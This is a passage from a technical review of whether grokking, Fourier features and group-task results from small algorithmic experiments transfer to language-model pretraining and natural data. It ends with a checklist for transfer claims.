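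The StableMax networks, whose norm grew as they generalised, cast doubt on this account, and the digit experiment has also held up poorly. Chou and colleagues repeated it and fitted a new output layer to the hidden features at different points in training. Before test accuracy rose, the new layer's accuracy was falling, so training was making the features worse. On modular addition and S5, by contrast, the features improved gradually, with roughly 5–50% of the improvement on test data coming before test accuracy began to rise, so the same delay can have quite different causes.

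The digit network ended at about 80% accuracy, while Chou and colleagues note that a support vector machine, a much older method, easily reaches nearly 98%. The 98% figure is typical of training on all 60,000 images, so the network's small training set probably accounts for part of the gap. When they went back to standard weights and the full training set, the delay disappeared, but they changed both at once, so the result does not show which change mattered more.

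### Delay without a neural network

*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) produced a delay between fitting the training data and generalizing in linear regression with only two training points. Each input x came with three distractors, x², x³ and sin(100x). The model started with a weight of 0.0005 on x and 0.9 on each distractor. It soon fitted the two points, but weight decay took much longer to remove the weights on the distractors. Validation accuracy lagged from about epoch 20 to epoch 1,000 and had roughly caught up by epoch 2,000. There was no delay without weight decay, and Miller and colleagues say that the unusual starting weights were needed to show the delay clearly.

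Gaussian processes needed no such special start. These models predict from similarities between inputs, and training adjusted only the scale of the similarities and how quickly they fall with distance. On one task, finding the parity of three inputs hidden among 37 irrelevant ones, validation accuracy again rose late, but only when the loss included a penalty on complexity.

The delay also grew in neural networks when Miller and colleagues added irrelevant inputs. On six arithmetic tasks modulo 7, it grew roughly exponentially with the number of random bits added to each input, up to 40. Together with the kernel machine that groks modular arithmetic, these results show that a delay requires neither a neural network nor an algebraic task. A late rise in test accuracy on natural data is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything like a Fourier circuit.

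### Looking for grokking in pretraining

A language model usually sees most of its training text only a few times, and nobody divides that text into training and test tables, so researchers have to construct a substitute for the split. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) proposes to monitor the change from memorisation to generalisation without a test set.

*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) takes pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps", and splits them into training and test data. A pair counts as training data if the text the model has trained on includes the shortest phrase that contains both the contrast and the words that determine which form is correct, here "cats sleep". Otherwise it counts as test data. The paper reports delayed generalisation for five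 kinds of grammatical rule.

This is the closest counterpart so far to a held-out table entry, but it measures something different because the model never had to memorise a set of labelled pairs. Phrases that occur in the text also tend to contain more common words, which a model learns earlier anyway, so a gap between the two groups is a sign of memorisation only if they match in word frequency.

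Fu and colleagues tracked the number features through transformer pretraining. Both the waves and the linear readouts improved smoothly, with no evidence of a sudden change.

High-quality text is running out. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book-length survey, draws on grokking in modular addition to suggest that training for more steps might turn memorisation into understanding without more data. The small experiments offer limited support for this. Their networks were trained on the same table entries hundreds or thousands of times, and longer training helped only when the training set included enough of the table.

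In the closest test at a larger scale, Fu and colleagues trained 300-million-parameter transformers on about 500,000 sums of up to 999, repeating each sum roughly 1,000 times. With AdamW, the model generalised late on one seed and never on the other. To support the claim for language, someone would have to keep training a model on a fixed body of text long after it had fitted that text, and find a late improvement on new text.

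### Training settings

Liu and colleagues found that the inverse relation between weight decay and the delay before generalisation held over about two orders of magnitude of weight decay for modular addition, but only between roughly 0.1 and 1 for handwritten digits. With less decay, the digit networks generalised sooner than the relation predicts. These were the same artificial digit runs, with enlarged weights and 1,000 images, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary image training.

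The finding that coupled weight decay leaves neurons idle has better support, because it also held in a small language model. Optimizer rankings seem unlikely to carry over from modular addition, because they can change between architectures trained on the same text. In Fu and colleagues' language models, Muon gave better readouts modulo 10 than AdamW for the transformer (85 against 72) and Gated DeltaNet (78 against 70), but slightly worse readouts for Mamba-2 (77 against 80).

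### A5 as a guide to language ability

On A5, suitable recurrent networks beat transformers of fixed depth. In *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, Li and Merrill (2026) looked for the same advantage in text. They compared Olmo 3, a transformer with seven billion weights, with Olmo Hybrid, a closely matched model that also has recurrent layers.

The hybrid predicted most kinds of token better than the transformer did. Its average advantage was 0.038 nats on content words, such as nouns and verbs, and 0.024 nats on function words. An advantage of 0.1 nats means giving the right token about 10% more probability. The advantage nearly vanished when the text repeated an earlier sequence. In controlled tests, the hybrid was better at tracking which person had which role or attribute, and the transformer was better at closing brackets.

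A second comparison used smaller models, with one billion weights. A purely recurrent model and a transformer performed about equally over all tokens, but the ranking depended on the type of token. The recurrent model was better on content words that did not continue a repeated sequence, but worse by 0.10–0.20 nats on tokens that completed a repeated five-token sequence. The advantage on A5 may therefore carry over to natural language, but it applies to only part of what a language model does.

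Li and Merrill argue that A5 has become less useful for comparing new recurrent designs, because some already solve it almost perfectly. A5 also has a fixed set of 60 states, whereas new people and objects keep appearing in a story, and the reader has to remember who gave what to whom. Li and Merrill propose tests in which the state grows and contains such relations. They also suggest that tracking this kind of state explains the hybrid's advantage, but this is still a hypothesis, because a content word can be hard to predict for other reasons.

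Group tasks can still help in designing networks. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), a recurrent layer in several recent language models, multiplies its state by

$$(I-\beta kk^{\top})\,\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha)$$

where k has length 1 and α holds a separate gate for each coordinate. As with DeltaNet, making a rotation takes two reflections. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Complex KDA*, noticed that the gates could supply one of them if they were allowed to be negative. With β = 2, k = (1, 1)/√2 and gates of −1 and 1, the product is a quarter turn:

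$$\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Siems and colleagues prove that one such layer can track every finite group of rotations in three dimensions, including A5. After training on sequences of up to 32 elements, it worked on much longer ones for S3 and, with declining accuracy, S4. Versions that extended only the gates or only β failed. Even the full version did not learn A5 from random weights in the standard setup, so A5 can still show a gap between what a network can represent and what it learns.

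The change also helped with a repeating sound pattern nearly twice as long as any in training. The new layer's signal-to-noise ratio was 38.1 decibels, against 2.8 for a transformer, although an older nonlinear recurrent network did better. In language models with 1.3 billion weights, the average score on common-sense tests was 54.06% with the new layer and 54.09% with ordinary KDA. The trained language model did use negative gates and larger values of β, mostly in its early layers, and the new layer ran at 96–97% of KDA's speed. The group tasks correctly showed which restriction to remove, but removing it did not improve the language model's average test score.

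### Properties that natural data lacks

Six properties make the small tasks convenient and limit what they can show. Researchers have relaxed each of them to some extent.

| Property | Experiment that relaxes it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An exact rule | Gu and colleagues made part of each answer follow addition modulo 2 and the rest a random Latin square | Networks learned the regular part but usually got the whole answer wrong |
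| No noise | Liu and Lu randomised training answers | Filtering recovered addition even with 80% of the answers wrong |
| Uniform sampling | Saxena and colleagues trained on sums with many zeros | Networks learned long sums that uniform data did not teach |
| Perfect symmetry | Fu and colleagues trained on ordinary addition in several bases | The base determined which remainders were readable |
| A complete list of inputs | Saxena and colleagues added up to 128 numbers | Learning was gradual, without grokking |
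| Tiny size | Fu and colleagues examined models with 124 million to 671 billion weights | Remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 were readable at every size |

The uniform sampling row has the weakest support. Saxena and colleagues chose their distribution to make learning easier, whereas in text a few words are extremely common and most are rare. No published experiment seems to sample a group's table with word-like frequencies. The last row covers only number features, so it does not show that delayed generalisation or the effects of weight decay also persist at that size.

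### A checklist for transfer claims

1. State whether the claim concerns a feature, a delay, a training setting or an architecture, and what result on natural data would count against it.
2. Look for the feature where nothing could have learned it, for example in token counts or in a model trained on shuffled numbers.
3. Keep only the feature, then remove only the feature, and measure behaviour both times. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) does this with five waves in networks that learn modular arithmetic in several synthetic languages.
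4. Intervene at the layer and position where the model computes the answer, since a circle elsewhere may play no part in it.
5. If there is a delay, repeat the run with standard initial weights and the full training set, and compare the final accuracy with that of a simple method.
6. In pretraining, check what stands in for the training and test sets, and whether the two differ in word frequency.
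7. Before recommending a setting or an architecture, compare the alternatives on natural data and report different kinds of token separately.
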